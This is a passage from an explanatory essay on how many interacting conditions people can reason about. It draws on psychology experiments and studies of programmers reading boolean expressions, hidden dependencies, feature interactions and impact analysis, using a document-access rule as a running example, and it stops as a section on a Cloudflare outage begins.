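Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. They also became less confident as the problems got harder. After the four-way problems, participants said things such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back", according to the University of Queensland (2005). Others said "I kept losing information" or "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account. Johnson-Laird and Savary's students, by contrast,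 were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People apparently don't notice when they have left something out, even though they notice when they have too much to think about.

The experimenters concluded in 2005 that four variables are the limit, but they counted variables differently from the 1998 paper. The 1998 paper counted the result as a variable, so a three-way interaction had four variables. In 2005 they counted four variables in a four-way interaction, because the descriptions combined the result with the first variable, as in "people prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes". People managed three conditions, had trouble with four and could only guess at five.

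Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, repeated part of this experiment with 86 college students, most of whom knew little about statistical interactions. After examples and practice, the students answered two cake problems of each kind, choosing from four options each time.

| Problem | Correct answers | Students with both right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
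| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 75 of 86 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 65 of 86 | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 63 of 86 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 50 of 86 | 65 seconds |

Adding a second three-way interaction doubled the amount of material and made the students slower but no less accurate. A four-way interaction with the same amount of material did make them less accurate, as the theory predicts. However, the students always did the first two kinds of problem before the other two, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the extra material.

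On the four-way problems, these students scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Those who had warmed up by completing analogies were about ten seconds faster on these problems than those who had only judged analogies, but not significantly more accurate. Du and Sun did not include five-way problems, so their experiment neither supports nor undermines the most striking result from 2005.

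### Conditions that can be taken apart

A rule can have many conditions without anyone having to relate them all at once. A chain of six ANDs has more conditions than anyone in the 2005 experiment could handle, but it is easy to check. The reader takes the conditions in order, stops at the first false one, and has to remember only that all the earlier ones were true.

Halford and colleagues give a test for whether a relation can be split into simpler ones. Suppose that John plays tennis at the school, John plays soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but they fit into two simpler lists, one of who plays which game and one of where each game is played. Combining the lists gives the original three facts and no others.

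If Mark also plays soccer at the school, the second list must show soccer at both places. Recombining the lists then implies that John plays soccer at the school, which is false. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces false statements. The place now depends on the person and the game together, so people have to consider all three variables at once.

A reader can break most of the access rule into smaller parts, even though administrator status is part of a five-way interaction. Tracing one case never requires combining more than two true-or-false values in a single step.

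A reader can even work out in steps when administrator status matters. The reader learns from the "locked" line that the document must have a hold on it and the account must not be suspended, and from the access line that the user must also own the document or have it through sharing.

Some rules with fewer conditions would be harder. One example is parity over four conditions, where the answer depends on whether the number of true conditions is odd or even. A reader would have to know the other three conditions to say whether making one true would change the answer from no to yes. Tracing a single case would still be easy, because the reader could take the conditions one at a time.

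The participants in 2005 also had no formula showing how one variable acted through another, and saw only the results of the interaction. Someone who knows a program only from using it is in a similar position. A programmer who can read the code is better off, at least if the code is divided into parts that make sense separately.

The 2005 experiment did not test whether smaller decision trees are easier to understand, but its result has been used to justify limiting their size. *An alternative to the black box*, a paper on scheduling jobs with decision trees, cites the result as evidence that the logic of a problem becomes incomprehensible beyond four variables, and limits the size of its trees for that reason. But a person reading a decision tree checks one condition at a time, and can follow a long branch without relating all the conditions. A smaller tree may well still be easier to understand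 as a whole.

### Objections and replies

In a commentary on the 1998 paper, Sweller agreed that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of difficulty, but pointed out that this number depends on a person's expertise, because it depends on what they have learned to chunk. Pascual-Leone, in another commentary, thought this made the theory too easy to defend. Without explicit rules about when people chunk variables or split up a task, the theory's supporters could explain away any success on a complex task by saying that the person must have done one or the other.

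Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied that their theory does have such rules. People cannot deal separately with pieces of information that interact, and researchers can identify those pieces by testing whether a relation can be taken apart. They added that they had predicted the difficulty of several tasks before anyone observed it, including one in which children judge which way a balance will tip. This is a good answer for tasks that researchers have studied closely. But Halford and his colleagues agreed that the complexity of a task depends on how people actually do it, so researchers have to find that out first. To predict how hard a program will be for a programmer, they would need to know which chunks that programmer has.

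Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle objected that people seldom need to relate several things at once. After learning to choose A over B, B over C and so on, both people and pigeons will also choose B over D, which suggests that simple learned preferences are enough. Halford and colleagues accepted this and said that people generally use the least demanding method that works, but argued that other tasks have no easier method. Someone who hears once that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John has to combine the two statements to know that John is in the middle, because the first alone would allow him to be first and the second alone would allow him to be last.

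They also said that putting more items in order does not require more complex steps, because a person can always add one item at a time, comparing three items at each step. This is consistent with another of Du and Sun's experiments, in which 220 students put letters in order from statements such as "B < G", without taking notes. They averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, a much smaller drop than in the problems about cakes.

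Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann, among others, thought that Halford and colleagues gave too little weight to knowledge. Halford's group replied that knowledge and capacity interact, so it makes no sense to ask which matters more. In their own studies, training helped children only once they were old enough to handle the number of variables involved. Those studies are less informative about adult programmers, who differ much more in what they know.

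The 2005 experiment was also limited to 30 participants and one kind of task. The exact limit it found might not carry over to other ways of presenting the same relations. In an experiment by Nadia Ali, a significant proportion of people misread line graphs of three variables or could not interpret them at all, while people with bar graphs did not make these errors. The 2005 experiment used bar graphs, so it avoided this problem.

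*What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* reports on a task without graphs, in which people reasoned from statements such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". Adding a third statement reduced accuracy more when each statement compared two qualities than when it compared one. This is some evidence that relations add to difficulty in combination, but it doesn't show that the limit is four.

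The limit may also be much lower when people don't know what to look for. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people simple bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked them to remember interesting patterns. One graph used four bars to show the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12, and one child had become shorter. 44% of people missed this when that child's two bars were apart, but nobody missed it when they were next to each other. Each group had only about 20 people, but three larger comparisons gave similar results, with 46% to 58% missing an odd pattern between separated bars and 13% to 32% missing it between adjacent ones.

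Boger and Franconeri suggest that people may be able to judge only one relationship at a time. This does not necessarily contradict the 2005 experiment, because participants knew from the incomplete description which relationship to work out. Four conditions may be about the most people can relate when they know what they are looking for. A programmer who has to notice an unexpected interaction doesn't know what to look for, and may miss an interaction between just two conditions.

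### Falling back on a simpler version

People who can neither chunk a problem nor split it up may solve a simpler problem instead. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three variables and analysing only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be correct, but the researcher would miss any three-way interaction.

In comments published by the University of Queensland, Halford warned that an overloaded worker "may revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision as a result. He considered this more serious than giving up, and especially likely under time pressure or when unusual combinations of circumstances arise. Because the simpler version is easier to think about, the worker may no longer feel overloaded.

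For example, a reader of the access program might forget about administrators but remember the other four conditions. This reader would be wrong about only three of the 32 combinations, the ones in which the administrators' exemption matters.

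## How programmers read conditions in code

The experiments in the last two sections did not involve reading code. Experienced developers usually trace expressions with only two conditions correctly, but when they have to say what such an expression does for all possible inputs, they get some of the simplest ones wrong almost half the time. They make these mistakes even though they read conditions every day and know what AND, OR and NOT mean in a programming language.

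### Sixteen expressions with two conditions

In *Tracing vs. comprehension*, Baron and Feitelson (2026) tested 362 developers on the 16 expressions that join two conditions with AND or OR, with or without a NOT on each condition and on the whole expression. The researchers recruited participants through WhatsApp, Reddit and Facebook groups and did not assess their skills, but 57% reported more than six years of programming experience.

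In the first part of the experiment, participants saw a few lines of code with an expression about shapes and colours, such as "square or not green", and a picture of one shape. They had to trace the code to say what it would print for that shape. In the second part, they saw similar code with a Venn diagram of two overlapping circles. Its four regions represented the cases where only the first condition is true, only the second, both, or neither. Participants had to mark every region where the whole expression was true. The four regions correspond to the four rows of a truth table, so this task requires general understanding.

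Participants answered 90% of the tracing questions correctly, with a median time of 8.8 seconds for a correct answer. On the diagrams they were right 70% of the time, and correct answers took 15.8 seconds. These are the results for the eight expressions without a NOT in front of the whole:

| Expression | Tracing: correct | Tracing: time | All inputs: correct | All inputs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
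| A and B | 97% | 4.4 s | 95% | 7.4 s |
| A and not B | 96% | 6.4 s | 92% | 10.8 s |
| not A and B | 96% | 7.0 s | 89% | 12.2 s |
| not A and not B | 96% | 9.3 s | 95% | 15.8 s |
| A or B | 98% | 4.2 s | 81% | 11.7 s |
| A or not B | 98% | 7.3 s | 56% | 16.9 s |
| not A or B | 93% | 7.2 s | 52% | 20.9 s |
| not A or not B | 91% | 9.5 s | 55% | 21.6 s |

Participants had to judge all four regions of a diagram correctly, which could explain the overall drop from 90% to 70%. Someone who traces single cases with 90% accuracy would get four in a row right only about 66% of the time. But that requirement can't explain the results for OR combined with NOT. Participants traced "A or not B" with 98% accuracy, which should give about 92% on the diagram, but only 56% got it right. They probably didn't trace the cases one by one, since four traces at 7.3 seconds each would have taken 29 seconds, and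 the correct answers took 17 seconds.

The diagrams may have added some difficulty, since programmers don't normally use them to read code. They also took more clicks, and participants always did them last, when they might have been tired but also had more practice. None of this can be the main problem, because 95% of participants got "A and B" right with the same diagrams.

Averaged over all 16 expressions, AND and OR were equally easy to trace (91% and 90% correct), but AND was easier on the diagrams (76% against 63%). The number of regions in which an expression is true may partly explain the difference. Participants got about 80% right on the eight expressions that are true in one region, but only 60% on the eight that are true in three. This resembles Feldman's finding that people learn a category more easily when it has fewer members.

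Tracing times were much more predictable. Without a NOT in front of the whole expression, a trace took about 4.4 seconds plus 2.5 seconds for each NOT. A NOT in front of the whole expression added about two seconds more than a NOT on a single condition. Formulas of this kind accounted for at least 93% of the variation in median tracing times, but for only 61% and 47% of the variation on the diagrams. The number of NOTs therefore predicts tracing time well, but is a much poorer guide to how hard an expression is to understand in general.

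### The cases that developers left out

"Square or not green" is true of every shape except a green one that isn't square. In the most common mistakes on the diagrams, people left out green squares, even though these satisfy the expression by being square. Baron and Feitelson suggest that people find it hard to include an object that contradicts part of the expression, as a green square contradicts "not green". This conflict never arises with AND, because everything that satisfies the whole expression also satisfies each part.

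The most common mistake with "not A or not B" was to mark only the region where neither condition is true, as if OR were AND. When a NOT came before brackets, some people ignored it, and others seem to have applied it to each condition inside without changing AND to OR.

Some students read "or" as exclusive, but this misreading did not explain any of the common errors. Developers may unlearn it with experience and still have trouble with conditions that combine OR and NOT. The experiment had no comparison group of beginners, so it can't show how much training had helped.

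The access program contains this difficulty. Its second line locks a user out if `suspended or (hold and not admin)`. To know when a hold does *not* lock anyone out, a reader has to understand "not (hold and not admin)", which is equivalent to "not hold or admin". On the diagrams, 61% of participants were right about expressions of the first form and 52% about those of the second. With the second form, participants most often left out the case in which both conditions are true. Here, that case is an administrator opening a document under a hold, which is the case the exemption is meant for.

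### Two ways to write the same expression

The conditions "not (hold and not admin)" and "not hold or admin" are equivalent by De Morgan's laws. Under these laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B", and "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A and not B". Programmers can therefore move a NOT into or out of brackets, as long as they also swap AND and OR.

Suppose that a shop offers free delivery unless a parcel is both heavy and going abroad. A truth table shows that the two ways of writing this agree in every case:

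| heavy | abroad | heavy and abroad | not (heavy and abroad) | not heavy | not abroad | not heavy or not abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | **false** | false | false | **false** |
| true | false | false | **true** | false | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | **true** | true | false | **true** |
| false | false | false | **true** | true | true | **true** |

Developers traced the two forms about equally well, with 88% correct for "not (A and B)" and 91% for "not A or not B". On the diagrams, the form with brackets was clearly easier, with 68% correct in a median of 13.7 seconds, compared with 55% in 21.6 seconds for the form with OR. People who misread either form tended to mark only the region where neither condition is true. In the shop example, this misreading would limit free delivery to light parcels that stay in the country.

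For the other De Morgan law, 95% were right about "not A and not B" and 85% about "not (A or B)", but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The form with AND did better in both pairs, although it has more NOTs in one pair and fewer in the other. Baron and Feitelson recommend that programmers prefer AND, use few NOTs, and avoid putting a NOT in front of brackets containing another NOT. The last recommendation matters most, because only 52% understood "not (not A or not B)", which means the same as "A and B".

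### Different kinds of negation

Two companion experiments used only tracing to look more closely at negation. In *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024) gave 205 developers expressions with three conditions, joined by either two ANDs or two ORs. The code first set each condition to true or false, with values chosen so that developers could not know the answer before reaching the last condition. Almost all the answers were correct, so the response times are more informative than the accuracy.

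People were slower with one NOT than with none, and slower still with two, but three took no longer than two. The researchers think uniformity helps because readers can treat all the conditions the same way when each has a NOT. People were also fastest with AND when all three conditions were true and none had a NOT. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they say it needs further experiments.

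When comparing equivalent expressions, the same developers found "not (not A and not B)" harder than "not not A or not not B", even though the second has four NOTs and the first has three, presumably because it is easy to see that "not not" cancels out. They were fastest with a plain "A and B" that was false, and significantly slower with "not (A and B)" when that was true. A programmer can replace the negated form with the plain one by swapping the if and else branches, although the branches were not swapped in the experiment. Times did not differ significantly for the two basic De Morgan pairs, which agrees with the later finding that the choice of form matters mainly for general understanding.

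In the other companion experiment, which is also part of Baron's thesis, 268 participants read short pieces of JavaScript. Some of the code checked whether a list of fruits had anything in it, which a programmer can write in at least three ways:

- `length > 0`
- `length != 0` (the length is not equal to 0)
- `!(length == 0)` (it is not the case that the length equals 0)

People took longer to read the forms with a negation and made more mistakes with them. They took longer with `!(length == 0)` than with `length != 0`, though they were about equally accurate with both. The first form probably takes longer because people have to work out whether the length is 0 and then reverse the answer.

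Negative words in names can have a similar effect. Participants were much slower with `!hasNoFruit` than with `hasFruit`, and made more mistakes. A computer carries out only one negation in `!hasNoFruit`, but a person also has to interpret the "No" in the name. `isEmpty`, which means the same as `hasNoFruit` but contains no negative word, was easier to read.

The one exception was code that repeats a task until it is finished, where people took no longer with `while (notDone)` than with `while (!done)` or `while (hasMoreWork)`. Baron and Feitelson think this is because "while not done" is a natural way to describe repetition in English. When the code was filling a list, however, people took longer with `notFull` than with `hasSpace`.

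### Longer expressions and nested if-statements

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, tested 220 professional programmers with longer expressions, in an online game with a countdown timer. Most of the code checked whether a number x was in one of several ranges, such as 0 to 10, 20 to 30, or 40 to 50. The most direct way to write this is a flat list:

`x>0 and x<10 or x>20 and x<30 or x>40 and x<50`

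The researchers compared this with other ways to write the same check. These were the error rates for three ranges:

| How the expression describes the ranges | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A flat list of the ranges, joined by OR | 8% |
| Between 0 and 50, and not in either gap | 16% |
| Not in any gap, below 0 or above 50, with a NOT on each part, joined by AND | 18% |
| Numbers split into two parts, with further conditions nested inside each | 25% |
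| One NOT in front of a list of everything outside the ranges, joined by OR | 36% |

The expressions in the third and last rows are a De Morgan pair. The form with AND had half as many errors, even though it has four NOTs instead of one. This difference isn't statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but it is in the same direction as Baron and Feitelson's results. The flat list's advantages over the nested expression and the single NOT remain significant after that correction. The form that excludes the gaps was no slower than the flat list, so expressions with a NOT can differ greatly in difficulty.

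A programmer can also split a long expression into a series of if-statements, each with one simple condition. Ajami and colleagues found no clear difference between the two styles. The if-statements took slightly less time (19.5 seconds against 21.2) but led to more errors (21% against 14%). Shape of Code's *How should involved if-statement conditionals be structured?* later reanalysed the data and found that people were both faster and more accurate with the if-statements. It speculates that a reader can forget a condition after moving past its if-statement, whereas a single long expression has no such point. Programmers observed during the experiment also said that the if-statements were easier. But the two analyses disagree about errors, so there is no strong case for either style.

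More experience made little difference to the results. Participants had 0 to 19 years of experience, averaging 5.6. After allowing for age and other factors, those with at least five years were about 15% faster, a difference just short of statistical significance. The tasks may have been too easy to show a larger effect. Ajami and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found a larger difference between novices and people with some training than among professionals. Training seems to help most at the start, and further practice doesn't necessarily make a difficult expression easy.

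### Why counting branches misses these differences

Many software teams use automatic measures to find code that may be hard to understand. One of the oldest is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. In its usual form, it is the number of places where a program can branch, plus one. McCabe intended it mainly as a guide to testing, because more branches mean more routes to test.

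An if-statement containing any of Baron and Feitelson's 16 expressions has one branch, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2. An extended version of the measure counts the two conditions separately and gives 3. Neither version counts NOT or distinguishes AND from OR, so each gives all 16 expressions the same score. Yet the share of developers who understood them ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on the expression.

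Code with a lower cyclomatic complexity can also take longer to understand. Ajami and colleagues compared different ways of writing code that checks three ranges. One version used six simple if-statements and had a complexity of 7. Another used one if-statement and one loop, which repeats the same instructions for each range, and had a complexity of only 3. Programmers who answered both correctly took an average of 47 seconds with the loop and 18 seconds with the if-statements. The loop calculated the ends of each range from a counter, so readers had to do the arithmetic themselves. A loop that looked up the ends in a list still took about twice as long as the if-statements.

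A newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, is meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) combined data from earlier studies, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder. But the results were mixed on whether they also understood it less correctly, and correct understanding matters most to someone looking for mistakes.

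### Mixing up values while tracing

Tracing is easier than general understanding, but it also becomes unreliable when the reader has to remember many values. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) began by measuring how many values people could remember with no other task. They showed 15 people ten lines such as "x = 4", for two seconds each, then asked for each variable's value. People remembered about seven on average, though five of the 15 averaged nine or more.

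In the next experiment, participants saw one line at a time, such as "t = x - 1", typed in the value they calculated, and could not look back. They continued until they made a mistake, on average around the eighth line. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 were answers that a person would get by confusing one variable with another, and the researchers classified the other 48 as errors in arithmetic. Confusing variables in this way would be similar to Oberauer's finding that people remember the words on a list but lose track of which goes where.

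The true number of mix-ups is uncertain because an arithmetic mistake can happen to give the same value as a mix-up. Such coincidences become more likely later in the program, when there are more variables to confuse. This could partly explain why the apparent mix-ups came later (median line 7) than the other errors (median line 3.5).

Programmers can normally look back at the code, so Crichton and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the whole program was blurred except for the line under the mouse pointer. In 45% of the trials, people read from the top down, as a computer would. In the other 55%, they started with the final result and looked up each value when they needed it. The people who worked backwards visited each line about 1.4 more times, which suggests that they kept forgetting what they had been looking for. When the program was divided into functions (named pieces of code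 that other parts can use), neither strategy had a clear advantage.

These experiments each had only 12 to 15 usable participants, all from an online marketplace for small jobs. The variables held numbers, not true-or-false values. True-or-false values might be easier to remember, but they might also be easier to confuse because there are only two of them.

### Naming intermediate results

A programmer can reduce how much readers have to keep in mind by naming part of a calculation, as the access program does with "locked". Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, tested whether this helps. They wrote six short mathematical functions in three ways: as compound expressions, with the parts given meaningless names such as "tmp1", and with the parts given meaningful names such as "mean". The 113 participants had to work out what each function did and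 suggest a name for it, which requires general understanding because the name has to fit every input.

The largest effect was on the hardest function, which checked whether a triangle had a right angle. Only 31% understood the compound version, compared with 73% for the version with meaningful names. For the other five functions, the differences between these two versions were much smaller and not statistically significant. Splitting up the code without giving the parts good names did not reliably help, and for two functions it seemed to make understanding slightly worse. A name like "tmp1" doesn't indicate what the value means, so the reader still has to remember how the program calculated it.

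Cates and colleagues recommend using meaningful intermediate names in general, because it is hard to predict which code others will find difficult. Their evidence is limited to simple mathematics, and some participants may have failed to recognise the geometry rather than misunderstood the code. It also doesn't cover names defined in another file, where the reader may never see the definition.

Most of the experiments on AND, OR and NOT avoided helpful names. Baron and colleagues considered using code that prints "happy" if `is_summer` and `eating_ice_cream` are both true, but realised that people might guess the answer without following the logic. They instead used unrelated colours and shapes, in snippets only a few lines long. Most conditions in real programs are also short, but programmers can usually use names and the surrounding code to understand them. This probably makes conditions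 easier to read when they do what their names suggest, but it probably also makes programmers more likely to miss mistakes when they don't.

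## How a change in one place alters behaviour in another

A familiar name can become misleading when somebody changes what it stands for. In the access program, the line about locks exempts anyone for whom "admin" is true from a hold on a document. Suppose that another file, which deals with staff roles, sets "admin" like this:

`admin = administrator`

The program also uses "admin" to decide who sees a dashboard, a page of charts about how the system is running. The support team would find the dashboard useful when customers report problems, so a programmer gives it to them by changing the line:

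`admin = administrator or support`

Support staff now have their dashboard. They can also open a document under a legal hold if they own it or somebody has shared it with them. Nobody intended the change in document access, and the diff contains no reference to documents.

### Three rows out of 64

The program now has six conditions (owner, shared, suspended, hold, administrator and support), so its truth table has 64 rows. Before the change, 18 of them gave access, since each of the original nine combinations occurs once with "support" true and once with it false. After the change, 21 do. In the three new rows, the user works in support, is not an administrator and has an account in good standing, and the document is under a hold:

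| owner | shared | admin | locked | access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false → true | true → false | no → **yes** |
| true | false | false → true | true → false | no → **yes** |
| false | true | false → true | true → false | no → **yes** |

The change takes effect through two lines that the programmer didn't touch. The lock line contains "hold and not admin", which becomes false for a support worker once "admin" is true, so the hold no longer locks that person out. The access line contains "not locked", which then becomes true. A reader has to follow both negations to see that counting more people as admins locks fewer people out and so lets more people open documents.

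To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to know that the line about locks uses "admin" to exempt people from holds, and that access depends on the result. The reviewer would also have to know that the company doesn't want support staff to open held documents, which may not be stated anywhere in the code. If the company's lawyers were happy for support staff to be exempt, the same change would be correct.

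Trying out the change would probably not reveal the problem either, because only documents under a hold behave differently. The programmer might log in as a support worker, see the dashboard, open a few documents and notice nothing unusual. A test with a held document would catch the problem, but somebody would have to think of it.

It would have been safer to change the dashboard's own line to `dashboard = admin or support`, which would have done the same job and left all 64 rows of the access table as they were. This change is no harder to write, but a programmer who doesn't know what else "admin" controls has no reason to prefer it.

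Software engineers call the work of finding the consequences of a change impact analysis. *Impact Analysis*, by Jönsson and Lindvall, distinguishes ripple effects from side effects. Ripple effects follow from the structure of the program, and programmers can only identify and allow for them. Side effects are unintended, and programmers should avoid them. The size of an edit is a poor guide to either. Jönsson and Lindvall mention that some of the most expensive programming errors, as of 1983, each came from changing a single digit in a previously correct program.

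### Links visible from only one end

A reader cannot tell from the line that sets "admin" that the line about locks exists. This is a hidden dependency, a link between two parts of a program that cannot be seen from at least one of them. The term comes from a framework for judging how easy notations are to use. Thomas Green introduced the framework in 1989, and he and Petre applied it to visual programming languages in 1996. *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998) explains that a dependency can be hidden because it is one-way or because it is local.

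A web page shows its own links but not the pages that link to it. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula for a total names the cell with the price, but the price cell doesn't name the formulas that use it. In the access program, someone who wonders why a user got into a document can start at the access line and follow the names back from "locked" to "admin" to "support". A reviewer looking at the change to "admin" can't trace its effects this way, because the definition of "admin" doesn't name the lines that use it.

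The links are also local, because each shows only the next step. Searching the program for "admin" would find the line about locks but not the access line, which doesn't contain the word. The reviewer would also have to search for "locked". According to Green and Blackwell, the difficulty of such a search depends on the length of the trail, how much it branches, and the effort each link takes. If ten lines use "admin", and ten more lines use the result of each of those, the reviewer has 110 lines to look at. People in this position "are tempted to make guesses and hope".

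A tool can follow all the links automatically, but it may flag too many parts as affected. In an example from Jönsson and Lindvall, each of six linked parts directly affects only some of the others, but following the links far enough leads from every part to every other part. The tool would therefore report that a change to any part might affect all the others. One remedy is to ignore parts more than a certain number of steps away, but with a limit of one step, the tool would miss the effect of "admin" on access.

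Another approach uses the program's history. Robbes, Pollet and Lanza (2008) describe measures of how often two parts have changed together, which can reveal dependencies that are only implicit in the code. These measures could direct a reviewer from "admin" to the line about locks if programmers had often edited both at the same time, but not if the two lines had gone unchanged in separate files for years.

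### Purposes scattered across the code

Searching helps only if the reader suspects there is something to find. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) describe professional programmers who reached wrong conclusions without suspecting there was anything more to find. They call a technique for achieving some purpose in a program a "plan", and they call a plan "delocalized" when the lines that carry it out are scattered.

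Researchers filmed six programmers adding a feature to a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers. Four were experts with 3 to 20 years of experience, and two were more junior. The program had about 300 lines of Fortran, and the task was to let users restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session. The programmers talked aloud as they worked, and three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

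One programmer wrote a routine for restoring deleted records by copying the existing deletion routine. That routine added one to a counter, which the documentation described as the number of changes made to the database during the session. He asked himself, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," and kept the line. But the main routine, which he wasn't looking at, used the counter to decide whether to save the database at the end. Restoring a deleted record undoes a change, so he should have subtracted one. As written, if a user deleted a record and then restored it, the program would save an unchanged database.

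Another line in the deletion routine set a pointer to zero, to stop a search routine elsewhere from reusing the deleted record. Four of the six programmers reacted visibly to this line. One was so confused that he followed the pointer through the program until he learned what the line was for. A more experienced programmer immediately thought of an explanation that fitted the documentation but was wrong, so his version sometimes searched the database unnecessarily.

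The documentation was accurate, and some of the programmers said it was better than average. But it described only what each variable contained, not what the program used it for. A comment saying that "admin" is true for administrators and support staff would have the same weakness. Letovsky and Soloway recommended documenting the purpose as well, though they had not yet tested whether this helped.

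The researchers thought programmers are most likely to rely on an unchecked assumption when it seems plausible, would take a lot of effort to check, and doesn't seem to matter much. All three conditions apply to someone changing a familiar word to give colleagues a dashboard. The study can't show how often scattering related lines causes mistakes, because it had only six programmers and no version of the program that kept those lines together. The mistakes it recorded were also mild, since they made the program do unnecessary work but didn't give users wrong information.

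### Features that work alone and clash together

The scattered lines in the Fortran program all served a single purpose. But large programs also contain features that different people wrote for different purposes, and adding one feature can change how another behaves. Telephone companies met this problem early because computer-controlled exchanges let them offer optional features from the 1960s onwards.

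Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives an example with Call Forwarding and Call Blocking. Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who blocks calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, since Bob is responsible for that leg of the call. Carol's phone rings because the blocking feature checks the caller's number, which is now Bob's. Each feature works as designed, and testing either one alone would not reveal a fault.

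In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight ordinary telephone features, including Call Waiting, Three-Way Calling and emergency calls. Of the 28 possible pairs of features, 20 had documented interactions, and some had more than one, for a total of 37. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of features, so 20 features would form 190 pairs.

Zave stresses that some of these interactions are useful. Suppose that voicemail answers whenever the line is busy. The phone company then adds a higher-priority feature that sends calls to a secretary if the line is busy during office hours. Voicemail now answers only when the line is busy outside office hours. The customer wants this, and nobody had to edit the voicemail feature to achieve it. But it is no longer accurate to describe voicemail as answering whenever the line is busy. In general, if one feature acts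 on condition E1 and a higher-priority feature acts on E2, the first feature's real condition becomes "E1 and not E2".

A programmer who reads only the code for voicemail would misunderstand when that code runs. Features are hard to understand together for the same reason that they are convenient to add separately.

### How much of a change developers foresee

People who know a program well might be expected to predict where a change will have effects. Mikael Lindvall tested this at Ericsson, a Swedish telecommunications company, where developers predicted which parts of a system they would have to edit to meet a set of new requirements. The predictions were part of their normal work, and the company used them to estimate costs and choose which requirements to implement. The system had 136 classes, which are units of code that group data with the operations on it. Jönsson and Lindvall report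 the results:

| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 |

The developers predicted that 30 classes would change. All 30 did, but so did 64 others. For individual requirements, the number of classes that changed was between one and seven times the number predicted.

The perfect score on the 30 predicted classes slightly overstates the developers' accuracy, because some of the classes they predicted for one requirement changed only because of another. The developers also made their predictions before designing the changes, and were free to implement the changes differently later. But nearly all the errors in the number of classes were in the same direction, which suggests that the developers were overlooking things and not just changing their plans.

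In *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998), engineers say they are sure how many objects they will have to change, but less sure how many hours it will take. *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998), a four-year study of the same project, found that developers were unaware of both their strengths and their weaknesses at prediction. Jönsson and Lindvall note that a cautious estimate of what a change will affect covers so much of the system that developers often can't believe it is realistic.

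General maintenance experience may not help much. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company. The most experienced were no better at predicting problems than those with little or medium experience. Beyond a medium level, more years of general maintenance work did not make major unexpected problems less frequent, but more experience with the particular application did. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in hidden dependencies, since a maintainer can't learn from other programs which lines of this one use "admin".

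The Ericsson study measured how well developers predicted edits, not how well they predicted behaviour. In the "admin" example, a developer could correctly predict that only one line needs editing without realising that the edit would open up documents under a legal hold.

### Finding a fault and saying when it occurs

Behaviour is easier to study in programs with optional features, because researchers can vary the number of features. Many programs let the people who build them switch features on or off, and some industrial systems have thousands of these options, according to Abal, Melo and colleagues. Each set of choices is a configuration, and some bugs appear only in configurations where certain features are on or off.

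Wąsowski (2018) gives a simplified version of a real bug in Linux. One option adds a call to a function when a terminal closes. Another option adds a line to that function which looks up data through a pointer, a stored memory address. The program has not given the pointer a valid address, so the system crashes if both options are on. If either is off, the faulty line never runs. In Linux itself, the relevant code was spread across different files and subsystems.

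*How Does the Degree of Variability Affect Bug Finding* (Melo, Brabrand and Wąsowski, 2016) reports a controlled experiment in which people looked for bugs in programs based on real systems, with three different amounts of optional code. Their speed fell linearly as the number of optional features rose, but the number of features had relatively little effect on whether they found the bug. Each extra feature doubles the number of possible configurations, so people presumably weren't checking the configurations one at a time.

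Programmers appeared to have much more trouble identifying which configurations a bug affected than finding the bug, even when there were only a few features. To find a bug, a programmer needs to trace only one way the program goes wrong, whereas identifying every affected configuration requires understanding how the program behaves across configurations. Melo and colleagues think this difficulty is a likely reason programmers introduce such bugs in the first place.

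*Understanding Differences among Executions with Variational Traces* (2018) tested a tool that shows where runs of a program differ and how those differences interact. People using it understood faults more than twice as fast as people using a standard debugger, and more of them succeeded. When a fault came from differences in the inputs, participants looked for the places where those inputs interacted. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the interaction, which the tool did for them.

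### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites saw error pages for about three hours. The company called it its worst outage since 2019. Its own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025), traces the failure to a change in a database's permissions.

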